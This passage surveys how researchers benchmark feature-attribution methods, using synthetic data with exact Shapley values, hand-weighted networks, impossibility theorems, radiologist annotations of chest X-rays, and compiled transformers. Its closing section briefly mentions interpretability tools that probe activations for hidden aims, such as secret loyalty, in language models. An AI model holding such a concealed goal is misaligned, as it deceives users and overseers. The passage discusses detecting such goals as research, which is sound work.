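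Researchers can test for this by changing one cell at a time and comparing the network's response with the known function Cᵢ. A network trained only on maps in which neighbouring cells vary together may respond erratically to such a change, but researchers would see this before blaming the attribution method. Setting the network's weights by hand would make the test unnecessary.

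## Known formulas and models built by hand

A network trained on data that follows a known rule may learn a different rule. Researchers can avoid this problem by computing the correct attributions from the trained network itself, or by building the network by hand instead of training it. Both methods are easiest with tabular data, which has few features.

### Exact Shapley values from a known distribution

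Computing a Shapley value requires the model's expected output when only some of the features are known, which can rarely be estimated well from real data. A table with 11 columns has 2,048 subsets of columns, and for most of them few or no other rows match the row being explained. *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (Liu, Khandagale and colleagues, 2021) presents XAI-Bench, a library that avoids this problem by drawing its data from distributions with known formulas. For example, if two jointly normal features have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ, and the second has the value x₂, then the first is normally distributed with mean ρx₂ and variance 1 − ρ². The library can draw as many values as it needs from that distribution and average the model's outputs.

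This gives Shapley values for the trained model, whatever it has learned, but leaves open whether a feature the model ignores should get credit for being correlated with one it uses. XAI-Bench can compute either version. The scores below use the version that gives this credit, and they are for a small network and features with a correlation of 0.5. SHAPR is a variant of SHAP that accounts for correlated features. The monotonicity metric adds features in order of their attribution scores and checks whether their effects on the output follow the same order.

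| Method | Correlation with exact Shapley values | Infidelity (lower is better) | Monotonicity (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAPR | 0.93 | 0.036 | 0.550 |
| SHAP | 0.81 | 0.050 | 0.537 |
| LIME | 0.71 | 0.053 | 0.517 |
| MAPLE (a local linear model fitted to similar examples) | 0.53 | 0.019 | 0.543 |
| breakDown (adds features greedily by effect) | −0.13 | 0.126 | 0.562 |
| Random scores | 0.00 | 0.114 | 0.525 |

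SHAPR leads the first column, as expected, because it estimates the same quantity that serves as the ground truth. breakDown ranks last in that column but first on monotonicity, which barely distinguishes any of the methods from random scores.

Liu and colleagues also imitated a real wine-quality dataset by copying the correlations between its 11 measurements. SHAPR again came closest to the exact Shapley values, with a correlation of 0.95. But on a version of the retraining test ROAR, it scored 0.55, below the 0.70 for random attributions. Liu and colleagues acknowledge giving up some realism to get ground truth.

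### Making the intended rule the most accurate one

*OpenXAI* (Agarwal, Ley and colleagues, 2022) addresses the warning by Faber and colleagues that a trained model may not rely on the features that define the ground truth. Its generator produces 10 well-separated clusters of points, and each point has 20 features. In each cluster, every feature has a 25% chance of counting towards the label, with a random weight between −1 and 1. The features are independent within a cluster, so a network cannot substitute one for another.

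They prove that the most accurate model for such data must use the intended features in the intended order of importance. Their own network is 90.3% accurate, but nothing shows that this is the highest possible accuracy. As with the bird photographs, an irrelevant feature could also change the score without changing any decision. If z is the correct weighted sum, a model that outputs z × (1 + x₄²) makes the same decisions as one that outputs z, because 1 + x₄² is always positive, but its score also depends on x₄.

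A network also has reason to use supposedly irrelevant features because they help identify a point's cluster. The first feature averages 6 in the first cluster and 0 in the others, so a network will probably use it to determine which weights apply, even if the feature's own weight in that cluster is zero. The gradient should assign this feature no importance, since a small change leaves the point in the same cluster, but a method that replaces the 6 with a 0 should assign it some.

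For logistic regression models, Agarwal and colleagues use the coefficients as the ground-truth attributions. On home-equity loan data, the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients had a perfect rank correlation with the coefficients. LIME had a correlation of 0.95, while SHAP and gradient times input had 0.29.

Most of that gap probably comes from the choice of ground truth. The gradient of such a model is proportional to its coefficients, and Agarwal and colleagues ran Integrated Gradients without the usual multiplication by xᵢ − x′ᵢ. SHAP instead measures contributions, so a feature with a small coefficient can rank first if its value is far from its baseline.

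A benchmark from May 2026 uses contributions as its key. Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, generated three tasks with 20 features, of which five or six matter. In the interaction task, the class depends on which of these scores is highest after the addition of some noise:

x₀x₁ + x₂,  x₃x₄ + x₅,  x₀x₃ + x₁x₄.

The ground-truth attribution is essentially gradient times input, computed on the formula rather than the network. Katakam's own method, AGOP-IxG, multiplies the input by a filtered gradient that emphasises the directions in which the network's output usually varies across the training data.

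| Method | Rank correlation with the key: linear | Sparse nonlinear | Interaction | Share on irrelevant features: linear | Sparse nonlinear | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| SHAP | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| LIME | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
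| Gradient times input | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.54 |

Katakam concludes that no method dominates across regimes, based mainly on ROAR tests with two real datasets. AGOP-IxG came last on one and third on the other, and the best and worst methods differed by less than 0.01. On the synthetic tasks, AGOP-IxG leads in every column above.

That lead may overstate how faithful the method's attributions are. On the two nonlinear tasks, the network fitted every training label, including those that the noise had changed. It may have used irrelevant features to do so, and a faithful attribution would then credit those features. A filter that suppresses them improves the score whether or not the network used them.

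### Networks that do one thing

Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) remove this doubt in *XAI-Units* by setting the weights themselves. Each test pairs a dataset with a small network that does one thing, much as a unit test in programming checks one small piece of software.

In the interaction unit, a feature x comes with a switch c, which is 0 or 1. The network multiplies x by one weight when the switch is off and by another when it is on, much as a credit model might count salary differently for young and old applicants. Suppose the weights are 1 and 3, and take the input x = 2, c = 1, for which the output is 6. The expected attributions come from setting x to 0 first and then c:

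score of x = f(2, 1) − f(0, 1) = 6 − 0 = 6,

score of c = f(0, 1) − f(0, 0) = 0 − 0 = 0.

The switch c gets an attribution of 0, although turning it on tripled the output. Setting c to 0 first would give 4 to the switch and 2 to x. The Shapley value averages the attributions from the two orders, giving 4 to x and 2 to the switch, so even an exact Shapley value has a mean squared error of 4 on this input.

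The gradient-based methods had no error at all on this unit. Their success depends on something that never occurs in the data, namely how the network behaves when c is between 0 and 1. The formula x(1 + 2c) produces the right output for both positions of the switch, and Integrated Gradients gives (4, 2) for it. So does the following network, for any x between −100 and 100, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0:

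−x + 2 × [ReLU(100c + x) − ReLU(100c − x)].

For this network, Integrated Gradients gives (6, 0), because the two terms with 100c cancel at every point on the path from the baseline. Lee and colleagues' network evidently behaves more like this one. The table shows mean squared errors for their hand-set networks and for ordinary networks trained on the same data.

| Method | Interaction: hand-set | Interaction: trained | Cancellation: hand-set | Cancellation: trained | Meaningful zeros: hand-set | Meaningful zeros: trained |
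|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0 | 0.124 | 0.175 | 0.108 | 11.9 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0 | 0.084 | 0.175 | 0.060 | 0 | 0.35 |
| DeepLIFT | 0 | 0.089 | 0.175 | 0.061 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.073 | 0.074 | 0.055 | 0.068 | 0 | 0.22 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.128 | 0.131 | 0.470 | 0.574 | 0 | 0.30 |
| LIME | 0.099 | 0.104 | 0.179 | 0.253 | 0 | 0.25 |

In the cancellation unit, a switch cancels another feature's effect. If the feature would have added 4, the expected scores are 4 for the feature and −4 for the switch. The gradient-based methods give both a score of 0, because the gradient in the hand-set network is zero once the cancellation takes effect. The Shapley values, 2 and −2, are closer to the expected scores. KernelSHAP approximates the same values as Shapley value sampling, so its much larger error probably comes from the approximation.

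But Lee and colleagues remove the switch first in this unit, reversing the order they use in the interaction unit. With the interaction unit's order, the expected scores would both be 0, and the gradient-based methods would be exactly right. The change makes sense because two zeros would hide the conflict that the unit is supposed to expose. Even when every weight in a network is known, the expected scores still depend on the order of removal.

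The last two columns concern features whose zero value matters. Lee and colleagues give the example of a heart rate of 0, which should receive a non-zero score. But their formula defines the expected score as the change in output when the feature is set to 0, so a feature that is already 0 has an expected score of 0. Methods that pass this unit would give a heart rate of 0 a score of 0. Using a baseline of 70 beats per minute instead of 0 would fix this.

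Another unit, which has abrupt changes in slope, has no expected scores. Lee and colleagues measured how much its attributions changed after tiny changes in the input, and those from Shapley value sampling changed least.

The clearest success was finding a software bug. In one unit, some features add the same amount to the raw score of every class. This leaves the class probabilities unchanged, so the attributions for these features should be zero, but DeepLIFT had an average error of 62.9. Lee and colleagues traced this to Captum, a widely used library, which applied a normalisation step at the wrong stage. Moving the step to the right place reduced the error to 0.

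### Counting coloured pixels

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) do the same for images in *AttributionLab*. They first trained a network on synthetic pictures in which objects at the centre and at the edge both mattered. The network reached 100% accuracy but used only the objects at the edge. They then built networks by hand.

Their main network decides which of several colours covers the most pixels. The pictures contain patches of known colours on a uniform, nearly black background, and the network works in three steps:

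1. For each colour, three small detectors check whether a pixel's red, green and blue values match exactly. Each outputs 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.
2. The network adds the three outputs, subtracts 2 and applies ReLU. The result is 1 only if all three values match.
3. Convolutional layers add up the matching pixels. The count for each colour is that colour's raw score, which a final step turns into a probability.

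One version has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters. Every patch pixel matters, and all pixels of one colour matter equally. Pixels of the winning colour raise that colour's probability and pixels of other colours lower it, so the correct signs of the attributions are also known.

Zhang and colleagues scored heatmaps by F1, which combines the share of attribution that falls on the right pixels with the share of the right pixels that the heatmap covers. A method needed a score of 0.5 to pass, a somewhat arbitrary threshold.

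- DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, found the right pixels but often got their signs wrong. It passed only when signs were ignored.
- Integrated Gradients and occlusion passed with the true background colour as the baseline and failed with pure black, although the two colours differ by only 20 steps out of 255.
- LIME's result depended on how it divided the picture into segments. It failed with one common algorithm and did best with Segment Anything, a large model trained to outline objects.
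- Grad-CAM passed for pixels that raise the output. To allow for its coarse heatmaps, Zhang and colleagues blurred the answer key.

They also used the network to check deletion tests. To imitate a trained network's erratic responses, they added channels that switch on for any unfamiliar colour and disturb the counts through random connections. They then compared each test's ranking of explanation methods with the ranking based on the known attributions.

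| Test | Rank correlation, with erratic responses | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| Deletion | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Sensitivity-n (compares summed scores with the drop in output) | 0.65 | 0.81 |

This supports the suspicion that unfamiliar inputs make deletion tests unreliable. We can infer little about trained networks from the size of the effect, because the researchers chose how erratic theirs would be. The second column may be more worrying, since the insertion test agreed only moderately with the known answers even without any erratic behavior.

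Zhang and colleagues did not build any transformers. Researchers in Delft have made test models of both kinds, convolutional networks and vision transformers.

*ShapBPT* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2026) chooses segments by merging neighbouring pixels of similar colour into larger and larger regions, then splitting the regions that receive the most credit. Every pixel in a region that it does not split further gets the same score. The paper tests the method on an ideal linear model, among others. Pixels do not interact in a linear model, so the credit for each region is exact and errors can come only from the region's borders. If 60 of a region's 100 pixels each contribute 1 and the rest contribute nothing, all 100 get a score of 0.6. This test is good for checking the segments, but it cannot show how the method handles interactions.

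### When a score cannot answer the question

Hand-built models can also be used to prove that a method is unsuitable for some purpose. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) considers users who want to know what happens near the current input, such as a loan applicant who asks whether a slightly higher income would help. Its main theorem covers methods with two properties, completeness and linearity. Completeness means that the scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's score depends only on its own function. The survey by Sarpong and Commey describes the result more broadly, as a proof that no method can satisfy a small set of requirements.

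SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both. The theorem also requires that the feature can vary continuously around its current value and that some of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood the user asks about. The class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any local behaviour of interest with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size are rich enough.

A user might apply some rule to the scores to decide whether the output rises or falls with the feature. If the rule is right at least 80% of the time for every rising model, the theorem implies that it is right at most about 20% of the time for some falling models. Guessing "rising" at random 80% of the time, without looking at the scores, does equally well.

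The idea of the proof can be shown with a single feature x, using the input x = 1 and the baseline x = 0. The first model outputs x. The second rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1.5 at x = 0.5, then falls in a straight line to 0.5 at x = 1.5. Both output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so completeness requires a score of 1 for both, even though the first is rising near the input and the second is falling. Changing a model far from the input can therefore give any local behaviour any score. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features, because the other features can be assigned constant functions.

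In both cases, the score of 1 correctly measures how much higher the output is than at the baseline, but that is not what the applicant asked. If the change in income is small enough, the applicant can get the answer from the gradient, which is 1 for the first model and −1 for the second.

The theorem concerns the worst case, so the scores could still be informative for the models that training tends to produce. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of five tables and three image datasets. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded the output, which gave them a known answer for each trained network. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost all the experiments, both in identifying the direction of a feature's effect and in identifying which features had a large effect. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much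 better on some of the tables, but no method did much better than chance on images. The image result is less informative because it concerns single pixels, which people rarely ask about.

The theorem does not rule out success with simpler models, such as linear ones, or with methods that lack one of the two properties. It also doesn't apply to a user who queries the model directly. Suppose the output can change no faster than the feature does, and the user wants to detect an effect of at least 0.01 within a range of 0.05. Under Bilodeau and colleagues' formula, n random queries detect it with a probability of at least

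1 − (1 − 2 × 0.01/0.05)ⁿ = 1 − 0.6ⁿ,

which is 92% for five queries. The cost grows exponentially with the number of features that may act together, and for ten pixels of a watermark it is about 20,000 queries. That is affordable for a suspected watermark, but an image has far too many groups of ten pixels to search for an unsuspected one in this way.

### Which failures carry over to trained networks

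Setting weights by hand makes the mechanism certain, but the resulting networks are unlike those in use. Each of AttributionLab's detectors responds to exactly one of about 16.8 million colours, so changing the red value by one step switches it off. A trained network would normally respond more gradually and spread a calculation over many neurons. Lee and colleagues suspect that this is why the gradient-based methods handled cancellations better in trained networks.

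Some failures do not depend on such details. The error in Captum could affect any network explained with that code. Gradient times input gives a score of 0 to any feature with a value of 0, whatever the weights are. The confusion over signs may also be general, since Zhang and colleagues saw DeepSHAP give opposite signs to similar neighbouring pixels in VGG16, a network trained on ordinary photographs. Nobody knows the correct signs there, but it is hard to see why such similar pixels should have opposite effects.

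Good results on hand-set networks are harder to carry over to trained ones. For the interaction unit, Integrated Gradients had no error on the hand-set network but an error of 0.084 on the trained networks. Part of that increase may have occurred because the trained networks had not learned the rule perfectly, and the experiment cannot separate this from error in the method itself. The zero error on the hand-set network therefore gives a developer little reason to rely on Integrated Gradients for a credit model with interactions.

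Compilers can turn a short program into the weights of a transformer, which makes it possible to build larger models with known mechanisms. Tests on these models would be closer to current practice, but a program that a person can write down in full still leaves out most of what a trained language model does.

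## Human annotations as the answer key

People can mark the evidence in thousands of real reviews or X-rays, and researchers can score explanations of any model against these human annotations, without needing a specially built model. But the annotations show what evidence a person would use to reach an answer, and the model may have used different evidence.

### Evidence marked in text

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) puts seven text datasets into a common format. Each dataset comes with rationales, the passages that people marked as support for the right answer.

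| Dataset | What the model has to decide | Average length (tokens) | Agreement between annotators (κ) | Documents compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | Whether a medical trial found that a treatment raised, lowered or did not change an outcome | 4,761 | – | – |
| BoolQ | The answer to a yes-or-no question about a Wikipedia passage | 3,583 | 0.62 | 199 |
| Movie Reviews | Whether a review is positive | 774 | 0.71 | 96 |
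| FEVER | Whether a text supports or refutes a claim | 327 | 0.85 | 24 |
| MultiRC | Whether a proposed answer to a question is right | 303 | 0.73 | 99 |
| CoS-E | The answer to a multiple-choice question of common sense | 28 | 0.62 | 100 |
| e-SNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither | 16 | 0.74 | 9,807 |

Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

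κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Correcting for chance agreement matters because most words go unmarked. Suppose two people each mark 50 words of a 1,000-word review, and 25 of those words are the same. They agree on 95% of the words, mainly because both left 925 words unmarked. Chance agreement is 0.05² + 0.95² = 0.905, so κ is only 0.47.

The values in the table are high by the usual conventions, but some probably overstate the agreement. For the film reviews, DeYoung and colleagues compared each of two annotators with their majority vote, which presumably consists of the words both had marked. Each annotator would then have marked almost all the words in the agreed set, which fits the average recall of 0.99. Precision was 0.69, so about three in ten of the words an annotator marked were not in that set. For FEVER, which has the highest κ, members of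 the research team re-marked just 24 documents.

Annotators can also agree on marks that are incomplete. The original annotators of the film reviews did not necessarily mark all the evidence. If a review praises a film in six sentences and the annotator marked two, a faithful explanation of a model that relied on the other four would get no credit. DeYoung and colleagues therefore collected exhaustive marks for parts of three datasets, with doctors marking the medical trials.

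The instructions to annotators can also exclude evidence. In e-SNLI, a pair is neutral when the first sentence neither implies nor contradicts the second, and for these pairs annotators could mark words only in the second. For "A man plays a guitar" and "A man plays for his family", the annotator would mark "for his family", even though the label also depends on the first sentence. If a model compares the two sentences, an attribution that shows this would lose points for highlighting words in the first.

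DeYoung and colleagues treat agreement with human rationales as evidence of plausibility only, and they use sufficiency and comprehensiveness to measure whether the model relied on a rationale for its prediction.

### Hits, boxes and the middle of the picture

For images, the simplest comparison is the pointing game, which counts a hit when the heatmap's highest-scored pixel lies inside the region a person marked. The score is the fraction of images with a hit. The rest of the heatmap doesn't affect the score, so a method can score well even if most of the pixels it highlights lie outside the marked region.

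Box overlap uses more of the heatmap. The researcher keeps the pixels above some threshold, draws a box around them and computes the intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = area in both boxes / area in either box.

A program can do well on both scores without using the network at all. Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, so a program that always points at the central pixel will often be right. If the object covers the centre of 60% of the photographs, this program scores 60%, and a method that scores 65% is only slightly better. X-rays are even more regular, because technicians position every patient in the same way, so the heart is always in roughly the same place.

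Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, measured how much of a typical score comes from position. The test set, ChestX-ray14, has 984 boxes around eight kinds of finding. Qiu turned each heatmap into a box, then moved that box to the centre of the image, to a random place or a certain distance to the side, and kept whichever of these controls did best for each finding. For cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, the control scored a perfect 1. Leaving this finding out lowered the average score of class activation mapping (CAM) from 0.49 to 0.42.

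On the other seven findings, CAM and Grad-CAM beat the control on between two and four, depending on the network and the measure of overlap. On a second dataset, CheXlocalize, the two methods beat it on two of eight findings. Three radiologists beat it on four to seven, so the control is hard but possible to beat. Qiu found no earlier study of chest X-rays that reported such a control.

The size of the box also affects IoU. CAM's boxes had a median area 5.92 times that of the radiologist's box. A box that large has an IoU of at most 1/5.92, or 0.17, even if it completely encloses the radiologist's. A higher threshold would shrink the box and could raise the IoU without changing the heatmap.

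### Heatmaps against radiologists

The best-known comparison of this kind is *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022), for which Saporta and colleagues created the CheXlocalize dataset. Radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding pixel by pixel, and a separate group of radiologists outlined the same images to provide a human benchmark. Saporta and colleagues then scored seven methods by IoU and by hit rate, also called the pointing game. The methods were Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Eigen-CAM, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, LRP and occlusion.

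Grad-CAM generally did best, but all seven methods did significantly worse than the human benchmark. Grad-CAM fell furthest short of it on findings that were small or had complex shapes. Pranav Rajpurkar, who led the work, said in Eurasia Review's *Common Approach To Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready For Prime Time* that the maps are not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions.

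The human benchmark is the most valuable part of the design. The edge of a hazy patch of lung is a matter of judgement, so even excellent radiologists will outline it slightly differently. An IoU of 0.4 is therefore poor if other radiologists reach 0.8, but fairly good if they reach 0.5.

But the radiologists had to outline the whole finding, while each network only had to predict whether it was present. The width of the heart is enough to diagnose cardiomegaly, so a network could use only the heart's two edges. A faithful heatmap would then cover a small part of the radiologist's outline. Some of the gap for small findings may also come from Grad-CAM's coarse cells, as with the small targets in CLEVR-XAI.

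Newer models have the same trouble with small targets. *XBench* (2025) tested seven models on 36 findings in 12,601 cases, all of them models that match images with text. Training on X-rays helped with large, well-defined findings, but the models still did badly on small or diffuse lesions.

Another approach is to ask the model where the finding is. *Beyond Diagnosis* (2025) drew a grid over images from CheXlocalize, named a finding that was present and asked for the cell where it was most prominent. GPT-5 was right 49.7% of the time and MedGemma, Google's medical model, 17.7%, compared with 59.9% for a specialised convolutional network and 80.1% for radiologists. The radiologists' marks are the right standard for measuring how well a model can locate a finding, but these figures don't show which parts of an image it uses when it makes a diagnosis.

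### An audit with average templates

In 2026, researchers at the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad compared radiologists' marks with heatmaps for four models that take both images and text: MAIRA-2, MedGemma-4B, LLaVA-Med-1.5 and LLaVA-1.5. MICCAI 2026, a leading medical imaging conference, accepted the work. According to the Russian article *Медицинский ИИ научился рисовать красивые тепловые карты* ("Medical AI has learned to draw beautiful heatmaps"), the researchers used three public datasets and an additional sample of patients with a collapsed lung.

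MAIRA-2 had the highest overlap, followed by MedGemma and the two LLaVA models. The researchers also made anatomical templates that show the average location of a finding and are the same for every patient. On typical cases, the models' heatmaps were no more accurate than these templates. MAIRA-2 and MedGemma showed image-dependent localisation only on atypical cases, where the finding differed clearly from the average.

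When a finding is where it usually is, a template will be nearly right and a model that examined the X-ray carefully could do little better, so the tie on typical cases doesn't prove that the models ignored the image. Atypical cases are more informative because the two strategies give different answers there. A benchmark of mostly typical cases can therefore give a high score to a model that has only learned where diseases tend to occur.

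The New Indian Express quotes the principal investigator, Syed Faizan, as suggesting that the models may diagnose first and then use the diagnosis to place the heatmap. Removing diagnostic information made localisation worse, which fits this account but would also fit a model that searches the image for whatever the text mentions, as a radiologist might.

Two radiologists then judged heatmaps in a study of 124 cases and rated MedGemma above MAIRA-2, the reverse of their order by overlap. The researchers attribute this to radiologists often needing to see the tissue around an abnormality to judge its extent, which can make a broader heatmap more useful than a tight one. Two radiologists are too few to establish which model radiologists in general would prefer. But the result shows that "agreement with radiologists" can mean at least two things, overlap with their annotations or their ratings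 of the heatmaps, and a developer who reports only one may be determining which model ranks higher.

### Three explanations for a mismatch

Suppose a network predicts pneumonia and the heatmap highlights the lower left lung, while the radiologist's box is on the upper right. The overlap score is 0, but it doesn't show which of three problems caused the mismatch. The heatmap may misrepresent what the network used. The heatmap may be accurate, and the network may have used something other than the pneumonia. Or the radiologist may have missed a second patch of pneumonia in the lower left lung.

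Covering each region and recording the network's output can help to separate them:

| Cover the radiologist's region | Cover the highlighted region | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Output falls | Output holds | The heatmap is wrong |
| Output holds | Output falls | The network uses other evidence, or the radiologist missed something |
| Output falls | Output falls | Both regions matter, and neither the heatmap nor the box is complete |
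| Output holds | Output holds | The network uses neither region, or either is enough by itself |

In the second row, another radiologist has to judge whether the highlighted region contains disease. The test also has the usual weaknesses of deletion tests.

Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, ran a test of this kind on several medical models. They divided each X-ray into a grid, usually 16 by 16, covered one cell at a time, and recorded how much the model's preference for its answer changed. They compared the resulting map with the model's attention weights and with boxes radiologists had drawn on images from the public PadChest collection.

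| Model | Share of attention in the radiologist's box | Share of the covering effect in the box | Rank correlation between the two maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 0.087 | 0.148 | −0.10 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (8-by-8 grid) | 0.198 | 0.031 | −0.12 |
| LLaVA-RAD | 0.066 | 0.005 | 0.14 |

For MedGemma, the marked region affected the answer more than the attention weights suggest, so at least part of the mismatch comes from the heatmap. Most of the effect of covering parts of the image still came from outside the box, which suggests that the model also used other evidence. LLaVA-RAD gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time, so its heatmaps had almost nothing to explain. Qwen3-VL is the most troubling case for overlap scores because it had by far the most attention inside the boxes of the three models, yet covering the boxes had little effect on its answers.

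Sadanandan and Behzadan also scored heatmaps against the outlines in CheXlocalize. They stress that no method put more than 22% of its attribution inside the outline for any of these models, while two ordinary X-ray classifiers passed the same tests. But for one of those classifiers, Grad-CAM put only 21% of its attribution inside the outline. On this measure, the contrast is much weaker than the paper's conclusion implies, and the case against the attention maps depends mainly on the covering experiment.

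There is also evidence of errors in the annotations. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), two radiologists reviewed 120 boxes that other experts had drawn. One judged that 58 of the boxes covered the main location of the finding, and the other judged that 47 did. Each box in ChestX-ray14 came from only one radiologist, who had already seen the label that a program had extracted from the written report. If the label was wrong, the radiologist was looking for a disease that might not be there.

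The same study asked three human readers 80 questions about X-rays, first with the image intact and then with the marked region covered. Covering the region changed 23%, 0% and 34% of the answers that the three readers had each got right on the intact image. Either the readers could often answer from the rest of the image, or the boxes were in the wrong place, or the readers guessed well. A language model that received only the text got 84% of the questions right, more than any of the readers, so it was evidently possible to guess well without the image. In each case, the marked region is doubtful evidence of what a model must have used, because people could often answer correctly without seeing it.

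Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, try to repair the answer key by keeping only questions for which a causal test shows that the region an expert marked affects the model's answer. This removes many cases in which a faithful heatmap would score badly. However, it also removes the cases in which the model relies on a timestamp or a hospital tag instead of the marked region, so a method could do very well on the remaining questions and still miss every such shortcut.

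Some models rule out one of the three explanations by design. *MedicalPatchNet* classifies each patch of an X-ray separately and combines the results, like BagNet, so its heatmap shows what each patch contributed. Its developers compared these heatmaps with Grad-CAM and two related methods on CheXlocalize. When a *MedicalPatchNet* heatmap misses the outline, it is unlikely to be misrepresenting the model, so the score tests the evidence the model used.

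A change that makes an explanation less faithful can even improve its overlap. Qiu's own method, PACE, multiplies a CAM heatmap by a second map, which marks patches that look unusual compared with 1,000 other X-rays. The second map comes from a separate network that was trained without diagnoses and has no influence on the classifier. In an exploratory comparison with boxes of matched size, PACE improved strict overlap on both datasets because the added information helped to find the disease. But the classifier had not used that information, and PACE was the least faithful of the three methods when Qiu compared them with the effect of covering parts of the image.

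### Marks as a target in their own right

Ji, Xue and colleagues, in *GTX* (2023), defend human annotations on different grounds. They want explanations that can stand in for an expert, for example so that a doctor can explain a diagnosis without calling a specialist. They argue that an attribution for this purpose should identify the features that truly cause the label. They acknowledge in a footnote that explaining what a model has learned is a different goal, and that such explanations need not match the ground truth or be usable by people.

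*GTX* combines five existing datasets. Three contain sensor readings from industrial test plants during deliberate attacks, with records of which equipment was attacked and when. One has photographs of manufactured goods with every defective pixel marked. The last is SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles. The marked features make up between 1% and 4% of the total.

The gradient, Integrated Gradients, LIME and SHAP all missed most of the marked features in most of the tests. For a logistic regression model on one of the plants, the gradient missed 89% of the marked features and Integrated Gradients missed 99%. On SQuAD, all four methods missed nearly all of them.

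These numbers are weak evidence of whether the methods are faithful. In a logistic regression, the gradient ranks the features in the same order for every input because it is proportional to the model's coefficients. The attacked equipment changes from one attack to the next, so even an exact gradient must miss some of it. The plants' parts are also connected, so if an attacker closes a valve, the pressure changes elsewhere, and a model may detect the attack from the pressure sensor.

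The marks in SQuAD are an odd choice of ground truth because they are the answers themselves. For the question "Where was she born?", the mark in "She was born in Warsaw" would be on "Warsaw". A reader can tell that Warsaw is the answer from the word "born", but an attribution that highlights "born" counts as wrong.

This failure is hard to see in the summary scores. Ji and colleagues report an F1 of 0.81 for the gradient on SQuAD, even though their own formula gives an F1 of 0 to a method that finds no marked tokens. The published figure equals the average of the F1 scores for marked and unmarked tokens, weighted by the number of each, which mostly rewards leaving tokens unmarked. Ji and colleagues also trained every model for five epochs without tuning, so some may not have learned their task well.

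Even so, the goal is reasonable. An inspector who wants to know where a bottle is cracked doesn't need to know how the network detected the crack. If a heatmap is meant to show where the crack is, its overlap with the crack is the right measure, and a method like PACE that uses outside information is acceptable. The heatmap is misleading only when someone presents it as an explanation of the network's decision. A developer with this goal should also consider training a model on the human annotations to find defects directly, instead of relying on a classifier's heatmap.

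Human annotations are also useful for detecting problems. If an accurate X-ray classifier has heatmaps that often fall outside the lungs, either the heatmaps or the classifier is faulty, and both are worth investigating.

### Asking whether people do better

Only a test with people can show whether an explanation helps them, and a review by Suh and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory found that such tests are rare. Human annotations cannot replace them. An annotator marks the image once, usually without seeing any heatmap, and the result is a fixed standard for location. A user test requires some people to make a decision with the heatmap and others to make it without.

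For a diagnostic tool, radiologists could read X-rays along with the classifier's answers, some with heatmaps and some without. The cases would have to include classifier errors, because the useful measure is how often the radiologists accept correct answers and reject wrong ones. A heatmap that makes them accept every answer more readily would raise their confidence and could lower their accuracy. Ratings such as those in the Hyderabad study don't measure the effect on accuracy, since a radiologist can like a broad heatmap without diagnosing any better with it.

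The two kinds of test can easily give different results. A heatmap that always highlights the heart will overlap well with the marks for cardiomegaly, but radiologists learn nothing from it because they already know where the heart is. A faithful heatmap of the timestamp would overlap with none of the marks, but it could stop a hospital from using the classifier.

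## Language models trained to have a known behaviour

Some tools explain a language model by reading its internal activity instead of scoring its input. As a transformer processes a text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or piece of a word). Researchers search these activations for things that a model's answers may not reveal, such as a hidden aim. They face the same shortage of ground truth as people who test heatmaps. Nobody has a list of what an ordinary language model computes, so if a tool indicates that a chatbot is secretly loyal to some country, researchers can't look up whether that is right.

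Researchers can also build a language model whose internal steps they know or train one to behave in a known way. They then know a circuit or a behaviour, but not the correct score for each input feature. Suppose they train a model to favour Italian food, and it recommends risotto when a user asks for a quick dinner. The researchers know that "favours Italian food" correctly describes the model's behaviour, but not how much credit "quick" and "dinner" should get for the recommendation. Scores for single words need a different design, such as the tokens planted in film reviews or the networks with hand-set weights.

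### Programs compiled into transformers

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) introduces a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. One of its example programs computes, at each position in a text, the fraction of letters so far that are "x". For "xacx" the outputs are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. In the compiled model, one layer marks each "x" with a 1 and every other letter with a 0. An attention head then averages the marks up to the current position, so an explanation tool that places the averaging anywhere else is wrong.

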